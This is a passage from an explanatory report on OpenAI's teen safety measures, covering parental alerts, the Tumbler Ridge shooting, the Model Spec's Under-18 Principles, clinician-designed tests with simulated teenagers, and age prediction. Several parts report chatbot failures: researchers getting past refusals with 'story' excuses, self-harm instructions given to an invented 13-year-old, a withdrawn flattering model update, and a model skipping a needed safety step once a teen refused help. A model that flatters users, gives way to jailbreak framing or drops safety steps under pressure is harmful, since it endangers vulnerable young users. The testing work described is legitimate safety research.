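This is difficult in practice. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with – and has a connection to authorities* asked whether OpenAI would call the police where the user lived or where the company was based, and noted that it could call the local police only if the user had shared a location. The question concerned threats to other people, but it matters at least as much for a suicidal teenager, who needs someone to arrive soon. A police visit can also frighten a person in distress. According to an article on the website Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI gave the distress such visits cause as a reason for not enforcing its violence policies too readily.

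Read literally, Altman's post committed OpenAI to calling the authorities when harm was imminent and the company was "unable" to contact a teenager's parents. That would cover every teenager who has not linked an account, because OpenAI has no way to contact their parents. The later, narrower descriptions left these teenagers with only the help that ChatGPT offers inside the conversation.

### Tumbler Ridge and the alerts about violence

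On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, after its abuse-detection systems flagged it for the "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

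OpenAI did not tell the Canadian police at the time. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained why in a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral.

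OpenAI also admitted in the letter that it would have referred the account under its current criteria. It had since loosened them because a person planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the date. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on those criteria to "several months ago", so some of it may have come before the shooting. OpenAI also admitted that its system for spotting banned users who return had missed the attacker's second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

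OpenAI promised the minister direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. Altman later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In April, victims' families filed seven lawsuits claiming that the company could have prevented the attack, according to The New York Times (2026).

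On 13 July 2026, OpenAI extended safety notifications to violence. It now tells a parent if it bans their linked teenager's account for violent activity. In a note added to its launch post, OpenAI said it did not intend the notices to cover fictional writing, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger, or abstract questions.

The notice is short. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* describes an example in which the parent first sees an alert about an "important update" to the child's account. Clicking on it opens a longer message saying that OpenAI has deactivated the account for breaking its rules on acts of violence. As with self-harm alerts, the parent does not get the chats. The parent also seems to get less help than with a self-harm alert. OpenAI promises crisis helplines and other support information with self-harm alerts but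 makes no such specific promise for violence, where a parent may have even less idea whom to call.

OpenAI took advice on the feature from several experts, including Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the advice only in general terms, as help in making the notices thoughtful, effective and useful to families. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, said more specifically that parents needed the right information to support their children, and that telling them about a serious concern, "with a route to more context", was a critical first step. The example notice gives a little of that context, but a parent who wants to know whether their son threatened a classmate or praised a past attack would have to ask OpenAI's support staff, who may not tell them.

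The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened in February, OpenAI made its promises to Canada two weeks later, and the notices followed in July. This timing does not establish that the notices were a response to the shooting. Engadget recalled the shooting in its report but did not say that it had caused the change. An OpenAI spokesperson, Jamie Radice, told Hemmadi (2026), in *OpenAI adds to parental controls*, that the July updates were part of the company's broader approach to safety and expanded on "ongoing work".

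The notices fill a gap like the one the shooting exposed. Previously, when OpenAI banned a user for violence but the case fell short of the threshold for calling the police, it generally told nobody but the user. OpenAI can now tell a parent about a teenager in such a case, and the parent can do things that a software company cannot, such as check what the teenager has at home or call a school.

It is very doubtful that this would have changed anything in Tumbler Ridge. Parental controls did not exist in June 2025, and the attacker was 18 by the following February, so even if her account had been linked, her parents would eventually have stopped receiving notifications. Her second account points to another weakness, since a teenager who is banned from a linked account can open a new one without linking it. Unless OpenAI recognises the same person, the parent hears about the ban but gets no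 alerts about the new account.

### The objections to telling parents

Every alert involves a loss of privacy, some of it before a parent hears anything. Altman argued in September 2025 that conversations with AI deserve protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He made exceptions for serious dangers, which automated systems would look for and might pass to human reviewers. Reviewers at OpenAI may therefore read a conversation that the teenager's parents aren't allowed to see. OpenAI says that it limits reviewers' access, requires them to work within secure systems and holds them to confidentiality.

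The alerts may make teenagers hold back in their chats, just as they might if parents could read them. Some might talk to a friend or a school counsellor instead, which would be a good outcome, but others might tell no one. OpenAI addresses this by keeping the alerts rare, so that a teenager can talk about a bad week without a parent hearing of it. No published study had measured whether the alerts changed what teenagers were willing to write. Belanger reported that one parent who responded to the launch on X wanted OpenAI to let parents review the topics their children discussed. That would help parents notice trouble earlier, but they would be monitoring chats routinely instead of being alerted only in rare emergencies, and teenagers would become more guarded.

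Clinicians who commented on the controls mostly welcomed them and asked for more. Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, called them "a promising first step". But she said that even very good software was not enough without human connection and the judgement of parents and clinicians, and urged OpenAI to fund or support research into how chatbots affect teenagers' suicide risk. The open letter called for ChatGPT always to encourage a suicidal user to tell someone they trust, which would work without a linked parent.

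Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who represented some of the bereaved families at the Senate hearing, was more critical. She told Belanger that the changes were "too little, too late" and that many parents did not know their children used ChatGPT at all. Those parents cannot receive an alert. When Hemmadi asked OpenAI in July 2026 what share of the accounts it treated as minors' had a linked parent, the company said it could not provide the figure. Even if OpenAI detected every teenager in danger, it could alert only parents with linked accounts.

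The hardest cases are those where the parent is the danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute created a test character for this problem called Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and says he will kill her if ChatGPT contacts him. Even if an alert leaves out the transcript, a father like hers would learn from it that his daughter has been talking about suicide, and he may guess that she has been talking about him too.

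OpenAI's published steps have reviewers judge how distressed the teenager is, but they don't mention checking whether the linked adult is safe to tell. Reviewers may hold back an alert when a conversation describes abuse. If so, it would help if OpenAI said this publicly, because a frightened teenager deciding what to type can't otherwise know. As Axios pointed out, ChatGPT is not under the mandatory reporting rules that bind human therapists, so those rules don't require OpenAI to report such a case to child protection services instead.

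A teenager in this position can avoid the link, but then no adult gets an alert. Letting her name a different adult would be better. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a trusted emergency contact for teenagers, "with parental oversight", though that oversight might have defeated the purpose for Amara. When the company launched Trusted Contact the following May, it let only adults choose someone, such as an aunt or a friend's mother, to receive the warning. Alerts about users under 18 could still go only to the linked parent or guardian.

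## Setting rules for how ChatGPT answers minors, and testing them

Parents get an alert only in an emergency, and only if their account is linked to their teenager's. The rest of the time, a teenager's safety on ChatGPT depends mostly on how the chatbot responds. During the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced some ways it would answer teenagers differently, but the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, had no section on teenagers until 18 December 2025. Researchers have since tested rules of this kind and found that they help with some dangers much more than others.

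### What a written rule can do

OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024. It covers topics ranging from weapons to tone, and it ranks instructions by where they come from. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) puts "root" rules, which nobody can override, at the top, followed by "system" rules, which only OpenAI can set. Instructions from developers (companies that build their own apps on OpenAI's models) come next, then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and a user can override them without saying so. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate in effect overrides the guideline against swearing.

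OpenAI created the system level partly so that rules could vary with a user's age. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Under-18 Principles as additional safeguards and lists them among OpenAI's hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. A 15-year-old can therefore get shorter answers or a sarcastic tone by asking, but should not be able to persuade ChatGPT to drop the rules for minors.

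The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, but it cannot itself block bad replies. OpenAI says it wrote the document mainly for people, including its own staff, developers and policymakers. It then trains its models towards the behaviour described, which makes some replies more likely and others less likely. The company admits that its released models do not fully follow the document, and gives four reasons.

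The simplest reason a model may break a rule is that it hasn't learned it yet, since OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour it expects to reach within about three months. Training can also accidentally teach a model something that contradicts the rules. It can't cover every situation that arises among hundreds of millions of users, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to refuse romantic roleplay only when requests contain a few typical phrases. It would appear to follow the rule in training, then break it when a teenager asked in slang.

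*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, found significant gaps in compliance despite the developers' promises. It cited an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI already had a rule against flattery.

### From the Blueprint to the Under-18 Principles

OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint on 6 November 2025, six weeks before the new rules. It wrote the Blueprint more for lawmakers than for its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025), the company hoped lawmakers would use it in setting standards for teenagers' use of AI. Several states were considering AI safety laws, and senators had introduced a bill to ban chatbots for minors. Axios described the Blueprint as an attempt to get ahead of criticism and shape what people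 expect of such products.

The company later adapted the document for other countries. OpenAI (2026) announced a Japanese version on 17 March. In OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, Ann O'Leary and Rafaela Nicolazzi called for regulation that would be "ambitious in protecting young people" while also supporting innovation. OpenAI has an obvious interest in standards it already meets or plans to meet. Lawmakers can still use good ideas from its proposals, but they would need to check what the company left out.

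At that point, OpenAI's instructions to its models about teenagers were mostly a list of material to limit. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) lists the same categories that the Reduce sensitive content setting covers, such as viral challenges and romantic roleplay. Such a list helps in deciding what to leave out of a reply, but it helps much less when a 14-year-old mentions that she has stopped eating lunch, because she hasn't asked for anything that ChatGPT could refuse.

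The Under-18 Principles deal with how to respond as well as what to refuse. In OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company summarised them as four commitments for users aged 13 to 17:

- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals.
- Promote support in the real world by encouraging offline relationships and pointing to trusted sources of help.
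- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
- Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

OpenAI also named the subjects that call for extra care: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and body image, harmful substances and risky activities, explicit or graphic material, sexual or romantic roleplay, and requests to help hide unsafe behaviour. When one of these comes up, ChatGPT should apply stricter limits, offer a safer alternative and encourage the teenager to talk to someone they trust offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

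The first commitment puts teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, including their autonomy. For users in general, OpenAI aimed in the October Model Spec to maximise autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible", and warned against being paternalistic. Under the teen commitment, a 15-year-old who wants an extreme diet plan for a bet should get a refusal and some advice about eating safely, even if they argue, as an adult could, that the risk is theirs to take.

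That ranking doesn't specify how large a risk must be to outweigh a teenager's freedom. Almost any conversation about sex, drugs or politics carries some risk, and a chatbot that avoided them all would break the commitment not to talk down to teenagers. Avoiding them could also be less safe. A teenager who asks whether it is dangerous to drink alcohol while taking a particular medicine needs a clear answer, and may turn to a less reliable source without one. The model therefore still has to judge each case, and training is least reliable for these judgments.

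OpenAI said that the principles in the December text had already guided its parental controls and its content protections for users who gave an age under 18 when they signed up. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the wording on romance, dependence and feelings.

### How an answer changes with age

Romantic roleplay shows the difference most clearly. A user might say they are writing a story and ask ChatGPT to play the narrator's boyfriend. Altman had written in September 2025 that ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but that it should if an adult asked. ChatGPT could therefore play the part for an adult, within the limits that apply to everyone.

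OpenAI's December rules prohibit ChatGPT from engaging in immersive romantic roleplay or first-person intimacy with teenagers, according to the technology site CW Pakistan. The chatbot may not act as a teenager's romantic partner or describe physical closeness, even in a fictional story.

OpenAI has good reason not to make an exception for fiction. A teenager reading a love story is watching two other people, but in a roleplay the chatbot addresses the teenager directly and can keep going for hours. Calling it a story does not change that experience much. An exception would also be easy to exploit, because a teenager could claim that a request was for a story. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate got around most refusals with similar excuses.

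The ban can get in the way of teenagers who really are writing fiction. As CW Pakistan describes it, the ban applies to the role ChatGPT itself plays, so ChatGPT should still be able to help a 16-year-old with a short story in which two classmates fall in love. But a model trained to avoid romance may refuse that too.

Stories about suicide are harder to set rules for. Altman wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT should help an adult with a story that depicts a suicide, but that OpenAI would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. Applied literally, this would stop a 17-year-old from getting help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. It would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's wish for ChatGPT to respond warmly to a teenager who says they want to die. In its December announcement, OpenAI asked for "extra care" with the subject, which leaves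 ChatGPT more room to do both.

The Model Spec also has an example, which concerns users in general, where someone asks for a business plan to start a tobacco company. OpenAI says ChatGPT should write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the reply first insists that the user justify the idea ethically. If a 15-year-old asked for the same plan for a business studies assignment, ChatGPT should probably give much the same answer as it would to an adult. Substances are on the list of higher-risk subjects, but a plan with a section on regulation does not help anyone smoke, and a lecture would be the condescension that OpenAI wants to avoid. The answer should change if the teenager then asks how to buy cigarettes and sell them at school.

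Of the subjects on the list, secrecy matters least for adults, who have no guardian to hide things from. If a 14-year-old asks how to keep her parents from finding out that she is hurting herself, ChatGPT should not help her hide it, but should encourage her to tell someone she trusts. OpenAI's wording does not require that person to be a parent, which is important for a teenager like Amara, the Youth AI Safety Institute's test character, whose father is abusive.

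### What the psychologists endorsed

OpenAI showed the principles to outside experts before publishing them. It named one organisation, the American Psychological Association (APA), which reviewed an early draft and, according to OpenAI, "offered important insights for the long term". OpenAI did not say what the association recommended or which suggestions it adopted.

The announcement includes a cautious statement from the APA's chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr. He said that the APA encourages AI developers to take precautions suited to young people's development, and to be more protective of younger users. He also said that children and adolescents "might benefit" from AI tools if they balance them with the human contact that science shows is critical for their development. He did not say that OpenAI's rules were sufficient or that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

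Evans also said that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise young people's experiences with AI and discuss those experiences with them. OpenAI's parental controls allow very little such supervision, since parents cannot read the chats or see how long their teenager spends on them. The APA's advice about younger users is also difficult to meet because the four commitments are the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, although ChatGPT can adjust its answers if a user mentions their age. Evans endorsed precautions in general, though a parent who saw the APA's name in the announcement might reasonably have taken it for an endorsement of the product.

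### Which tests came before the rules

After the December update, Fox News reported that many experts thought the real test would be how the rules worked in practice. The published tests are easy to confuse because they cover different models and some predate the rules.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, by OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026), measured how closely the company's models followed the Model Spec as a whole. *SAFE-Teen*, by Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), is the only one of these tests published after ChatGPT for Teens launched, but it tested the underlying models, not the teen version. The table lists these alongside the tests by campaigners and reviewers.

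| Test | Date | What the testers used | Age of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Published August 2025, before the rules | ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o | 13 |
| Common Sense Media | Published October 2025, before the rules | ChatGPT | Under 18 |
| Guo and Wolfe | Published March 2026, after the rules | Six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Thinking | No teen account |
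| Youth AI Safety Institute | July to August 2026, after the rules but before ChatGPT for Teens | ChatGPT | 13 |
| Mock and colleagues | Published November 2026, after ChatGPT for Teens | 18 models and settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | Simulated, 13 to 17 |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT when it still gave teenagers and adults almost the same answers. The researchers invented three 13-year-olds and prepared a separate set of 20 prompts for each, according to Vilcarino (2025) in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*. The group reported in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) that within two minutes ChatGPT had told one of the invented children how to injure herself "safely".

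The larger figure, more than half of 1,200 responses classed as dangerous, came from repeating the same questions. There were three sets of 20 prompts, so the researchers must have collected about 20 answers to each prompt. The repetition makes it less likely that a few unusual replies skewed the result, but it doesn't widen the range of situations tested. The findings appeared on 6 August 2025, a day before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model was almost certainly GPT-4o or another of that generation. They are good evidence of what OpenAI needed to fix, but not of whether the Under-18 Principles fixed it.

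Common Sense Media's "High Risk" rating from October 2025 also predates the principles. Citing the organisation's work, Mock and colleagues report that AI chatbots in general gave crisis resources when a teenager mentioned distress explicitly, but failed to deal with warning signs spread across several messages. For example, a teenager might say that she has given away her guitar, and later that nobody will have to worry about her soon, without ever using a word that triggers the standard response.

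The Youth AI Safety Institute's test in the summer of 2026 came closest to testing what a real 13-year-old would have used under the December rules, because it ran on a registered teen account. The two alerts the parent received during the test show how OpenAI's notification system worked, not how well ChatGPT replied.

### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI has more data than anyone else on how its models behave, but its published scores include little about minors. Guo and Wolfe used AI models to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply using the Model Spec and a note on what compliance meant in that case. It scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers used the median. Only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules.

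By this measure GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82 per cent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent. The newer GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 84 and 87 per cent. The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, but Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of it comes from judging older models by rules written after OpenAI had trained them. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also graded its own answers. That might have raised its score, although people had checked the scoring notes against sample replies.

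Guo and Wolfe do not discuss a separate score for the Under-18 Principles. Any such score would rest on few examples, since the whole test averages fewer than three conversations per point covered. They call the test a "low-resolution view" and say its prompts represent simple, everyday requests, with no tricks. Teenagers who want something ChatGPT has refused will try tricks, and the worst failures in the Raine case came after months of conversation.

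OpenAI also publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, when it releases a model. The card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* gives results on prompts built from cases that OpenAI's existing models had handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The main score is how often the model avoided producing content that OpenAI's policies disallow.

This can miss what matters most for teenagers. If the girl who has given away her guitar got a friendly reply about learning another instrument, the reply would pass because it contains nothing that OpenAI disallows, though a good counsellor would have asked her why she gave the guitar away. A flirtatious reply may also be acceptable for an adult but forbidden for a 14-year-old, so a general score cannot show whether a model follows rules for minors unless the test identifies the user to the model as a minor.

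OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* card that it tested the model without system-level safeguards. Those safeguards might catch some bad replies before a teenager saw them, so ChatGPT could perform better than the model's score suggests. To judge the under-18 rules, an outsider would want OpenAI to run the same hard prompts on the finished product from both an adult account and a teen account, and publish both results.

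### Testing the rules with simulated teenagers

Mock and colleagues did something close to this, though with models instead of the finished product. The researchers, from the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, wanted to know whether telling a chatbot that its user is a teenager makes it safer, and what happens when the teenager resists. Nearly one in five teenagers and young adults in the United States use AI for mental health advice, according to a survey they cite.

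Twelve clinicians helped design the test. They wrote 106 cases, some based on patients they had treated, with identifying details removed. Each case included the teenager's situation, an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later, and what a safe chatbot should do. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies.

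To test the effect of a teenager's resistance, the researchers ran a conversation up to a decisive moment, copied it and gave each copy a different next message. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and said no in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so the researchers could attribute any later difference to the teenager's response. Variations like these turned the 106 cases into 983 versions, and the researchers scored 32,555 conversations in all.

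They ran each version with no added instructions and again with a prompt based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. The prompt stated that the user was 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, and direct a teenager in immediate danger to emergency help.

The condition without instructions matters for other companies' apps, because a developer who builds a homework app on an OpenAI model cannot assume that the model will recognize that a user is a child. OpenAI has released teen safety policies for outside developers, but developers have to choose to add them.

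Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, judged the conversations against 22 safety criteria. Across all the chatbots, the failure rate fell from 43.3 per cent without the prompt to 24.9 per cent with it. Every chatbot failed less often with the prompt, but none stopped failing. Without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0 per cent.

A chatbot failed a criterion in a case if it failed in any version of that case, so one bad conversation among several was enough. These percentages are therefore closer to the chance that some teenager's behaviour will expose a weakness in a chatbot than to the share of replies that were unsafe. In single conversations where the teenager accepted or refused help, the failure rates were about 13 per cent with the prompt and 20 to 24 per cent without it.

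The effect of the prompt varied enormously between dangers:

| What the chatbot got wrong | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged emotional dependence, or did not help reduce it | 54% | 15% |
| Crossed a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helped with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Did not respond to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

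The prompt worked best where it named something the chatbot should not do. "Avoid romantic roleplay" is easy to follow because the request is usually explicit in the teenager's message. Indirect suicide risk is harder to detect, since the chatbot first has to recognise that a remark about a guitar might be about suicide. Failures to respond properly to recent self-harm also stayed close to 75 per cent. Clinicians expected the chatbot to ask about the injury and any wish to die, but the prompt did little to make it ask.

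Even the best results, those on emotional dependence, were partial. With the prompt, the share of responses that met the criterion only partly rose from 42 per cent to 67 per cent, and the share that were fully satisfactory rose from about 4 per cent to 18 per cent. In most cases the chatbot no longer made things worse, but it did not do everything the clinicians wanted.

Some of the clinicians' standards are also stricter than OpenAI's stated rules. With the prompt, chatbots still broke the criterion against diagnosing mental health conditions in 60 per cent of cases, and the one against diagnosing physical conditions in 66 per cent. Diagnosis is not among the higher-risk subjects OpenAI named in December. A teenager with no doctor might be glad to hear that their symptoms sound like anxiety, but might stop seeking a proper assessment if the chatbot sounds confident.

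Resistance made several failures more common. When the teenager put emotional pressure on a chatbot that had set a limit, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and 9.9 points with it. Failures on help with substance misuse rose by 11.9 points without the prompt and 4.0 with it. When the teenager refused outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it. The Under-18 Principles seem to help protect a teenager who says the chatbot is the only one they want to talk to.

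It is uncertain how far these results apply to ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's instructions for teen accounts are not public, so the researchers wrote an approximation. The product also has classifiers that may block a reply, which would make it safer than the models in the test. But it can draw on memory and months of past conversation, while the simulated chats ended after 20 exchanges. GPT-6.1 Sol also achieved its strong results at its maximum reasoning setting, which gives it the most time to think before it answers, and a teenager on a free account may get a weaker model or setting.

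The scoring is also open to doubt. The researchers checked the automated judge against clinicians on 30 conversations, and it matched the majority's verdict 91 per cent of the time, but most of those verdicts were about whether a criterion applied. Both the judge and the majority rated the quality of a response in only 58 cases, where their agreement was moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The clinicians sometimes disagreed with each other too, and no teenagers checked whether the simulated ones sounded realistic. A gap of a few points between two chatbots may therefore mean nothing, but a fall from 54 to 15 per cent is hard to explain as a scoring error.

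The researchers also looked at why chatbots failed by reading the reasoning text that some produce before replying. They could read the actual reasoning of nine models, none of them from OpenAI, which provides only summaries. When the text showed no sign that the model had detected a risk, 66 per cent of replies failed. The failure rate was 58 per cent when the model detected the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, and 14 per cent when the text contained a full plan. Some of the cases with full plans may have been easier, but the gap suggests that rules should specify what a model should do next as well as what it should look for.

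In 6 per cent of cases, the reasoning text mentioned the risk but then rejected or postponed a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. One model reasoned that the user "explicitly said they don't want to tell anyone", so it would not push. A school counsellor who heard this from a 14-year-old would probably wait a little and then ask again, though not pushing might pass for respect with an adult.

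## Working out which users are under 18

OpenAI can apply its rules for minors only to accounts it treats as belonging to minors. A 14-year-old who tells ChatGPT she is 21 gets the adult version unless OpenAI finds out. The company now checks age by asking users, predicting it from how they behave, and demanding proof. The pressure to demand proof began in Italy in 2023, two years before the Raine case.

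### Italy's demand for age checks

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted after press reports of a data breach, but it was also worried about children. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), OpenAI offered the service to people over 13 without checking their age, so children could get answers unsuited to their development.

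On 11 April, the authority told OpenAI what it would have to do to get the ban suspended. Two of the nine measures in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) concerned age. By 30 April, OpenAI had to make every user in Italy pass an age gate, a page that asks users their age and turns away those who say they are minors. By 31 May, it had to submit a plan for age verification that would keep out children under 13, as well as 13- to 17-year-olds whose parents had not consented. It had to begin carrying out the plan by 30 September. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, saying that it had met the conditions due that month, according to Fortune (2023).

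In November 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches of European data protection law, including its failure to set up age verification. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the decision because the authority had lost the power to make it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator became the company's lead authority in Europe. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date, but the court held that the authority should have handed the unfinished case to Ireland.

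The court considered only one of OpenAI's ten objections to the decision, the one about jurisdiction, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law by failing to check ages.

OpenAI's lawsuit challenged the 2024 decision, not the April 2023 order, and the company still requires age checks in Italy. An earlier version of its help page, quoted by PC Gamer, gave Italian users 60 days to verify their age before they lost certain features. Users who miss the deadline can now lose access to their whole account until they complete a check. According to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*, users aged 13 to 17 then need a parent or guardian to complete the check. In the United States, OpenAI still does not check for a parent's permission.

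Under the Italian system, an adult may also have to prove their age twice. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that people recover a deactivated account through a check by the payments company Stripe, but this check does not change whether ChatGPT treats them as a teenager. To leave the teen version, they need a second check by another company, Persona.

### Asking, predicting and verifying

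| Method | What OpenAI receives | Who gets past it | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The age or birth date the user enters | Anyone who enters a false one | A few seconds |
| Predicting | An estimate based on the account and how the person uses it | Teenagers whose use resembles an adult's | No documents, but OpenAI analyses their activity |
| Verifying | A date of birth or an age estimate from Persona | A teenager who gets an adult to do the check | A selfie, a government ID, or both |

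Asking users their age works well for teenagers who tell the truth, because they get the teen protections as soon as they sign up and OpenAI doesn't have to study their behaviour or see an identity document. But lying is still very easy. When the Youth AI Safety Institute opened test accounts in the United States in summer 2026, ChatGPT asked for an age each time but never for proof.

OpenAI introduced age prediction mainly to find teenagers it couldn't identify by asking users their age. The content limits no longer depended on a family linking accounts or a teenager giving their true age, so they depended much more on how accurately OpenAI could predict users' ages.

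### How age prediction works

OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September 2025 and began rolling it out on 20 January 2026, with the EU due to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in November 2026, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

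For example, a user might have an account opened last September, rarely use it during school hours, and ask about quadratic equations and driving tests in the evenings. Together, these signals make it more likely that the user is 16, though a maths tutor could have the same habits. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT turns on the teen protections automatically. OpenAI has not explained how much weight each signal gets or how certain the estimate has to be.

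In September 2025, OpenAI promised to treat anyone whose age it was unsure about as a minor. Taken literally, that would cover almost every new account, because the company knows very little about new users. But when the institute's testers registered several accounts with a stated age of 19, they got the adult version. OpenAI apparently accepts a stated adult age until it finds evidence against it, which makes the promise much weaker than it sounds.

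An age estimate can change as the account builds up more history. If OpenAI moves someone from the adult version to the teen one, they keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age.

OpenAI gives more warning when it moves someone from the teen version to the adult one. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says users will get about a week's notice and a reminder around the date of the change. But only the teenager can correct a mistake, and a 15-year-old who is about to get the adult version by mistake has little reason to send a company a selfie to prevent it.

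Families can check the "Age" entry in the account settings to see whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18 or as an adult, but nobody can edit the date of birth there.

### Proving an age to Persona

OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-verification company, to correct mistakes about users' ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID such as a passport or driving licence, or both. When someone provides an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. The name, birth date and photo must be visible, but the user can cover the document number.

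According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives and stores only a date of birth or an age estimate, never the image itself. It then stops running age prediction on the account.

In January, OpenAI said that adults it had wrongly placed in the teen version would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". By November, it was warning on its help page that verification was not available for every account. Adults could verify at any time if a new age estimate had moved them out of the adult version, but others had to check their settings for the option. An adult who entered the wrong birth year at sign-up might therefore have no obvious way to correct it. The mobile apps were also showing the option to some people who could not use it, which OpenAI described as a temporary fault.

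### What happens when OpenAI moves the threshold

Any system that predicts age will miss some teenagers and flag some adults. A worked example shows how these errors add up. **All the figures in it are assumed, and none comes from OpenAI.**

Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million accounts, of which 10 million belong to teenagers and 90 million to adults. The system catches 88 per cent of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It then places 8.8 million teenagers and 4.5 million adults in the teen version, and misses 1.2 million teenagers. Adults make up about a third of the accounts it flags because, as with the flags for self-harm, a small error rate in a much larger group produces a lot of mistakes.

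ChatGPT applies the teen protections when the model's estimate of the probability that a user is under 18 reaches a threshold. OpenAI can change the balance by moving that threshold. The next table adds assumed results for a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Evidence needed to flag an account | Teenagers caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Teenagers missed | Adults misplaced | Adults among those flagged |
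|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 75% | 2% | 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 19% |
| Moderate | 88% | 5% | 1.2 million | 4.5 million | 34% |
| Weak | 95% | 12% | 0.5 million | 10.8 million | 53% |

Accepting moderate rather than strong evidence that a user is under 18 protects another 1.3 million teenagers but wrongly treats another 2.7 million adults as teenagers, or about two adults for each teenager. Accepting weak evidence as well protects 700,000 more teenagers but misclassifies 6.3 million more adults, or nine for each teenager. The last few teenagers are the hardest to find because their accounts look most like adults' accounts.

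OpenAI's promise to take the safer route when in doubt implies a fairly low threshold for treating a user as under 18. There is a good case for this, because an adult mistaken for a teenager loses access to some material and can usually get it back, while a teenager who isn't identified may use the adult version for years.

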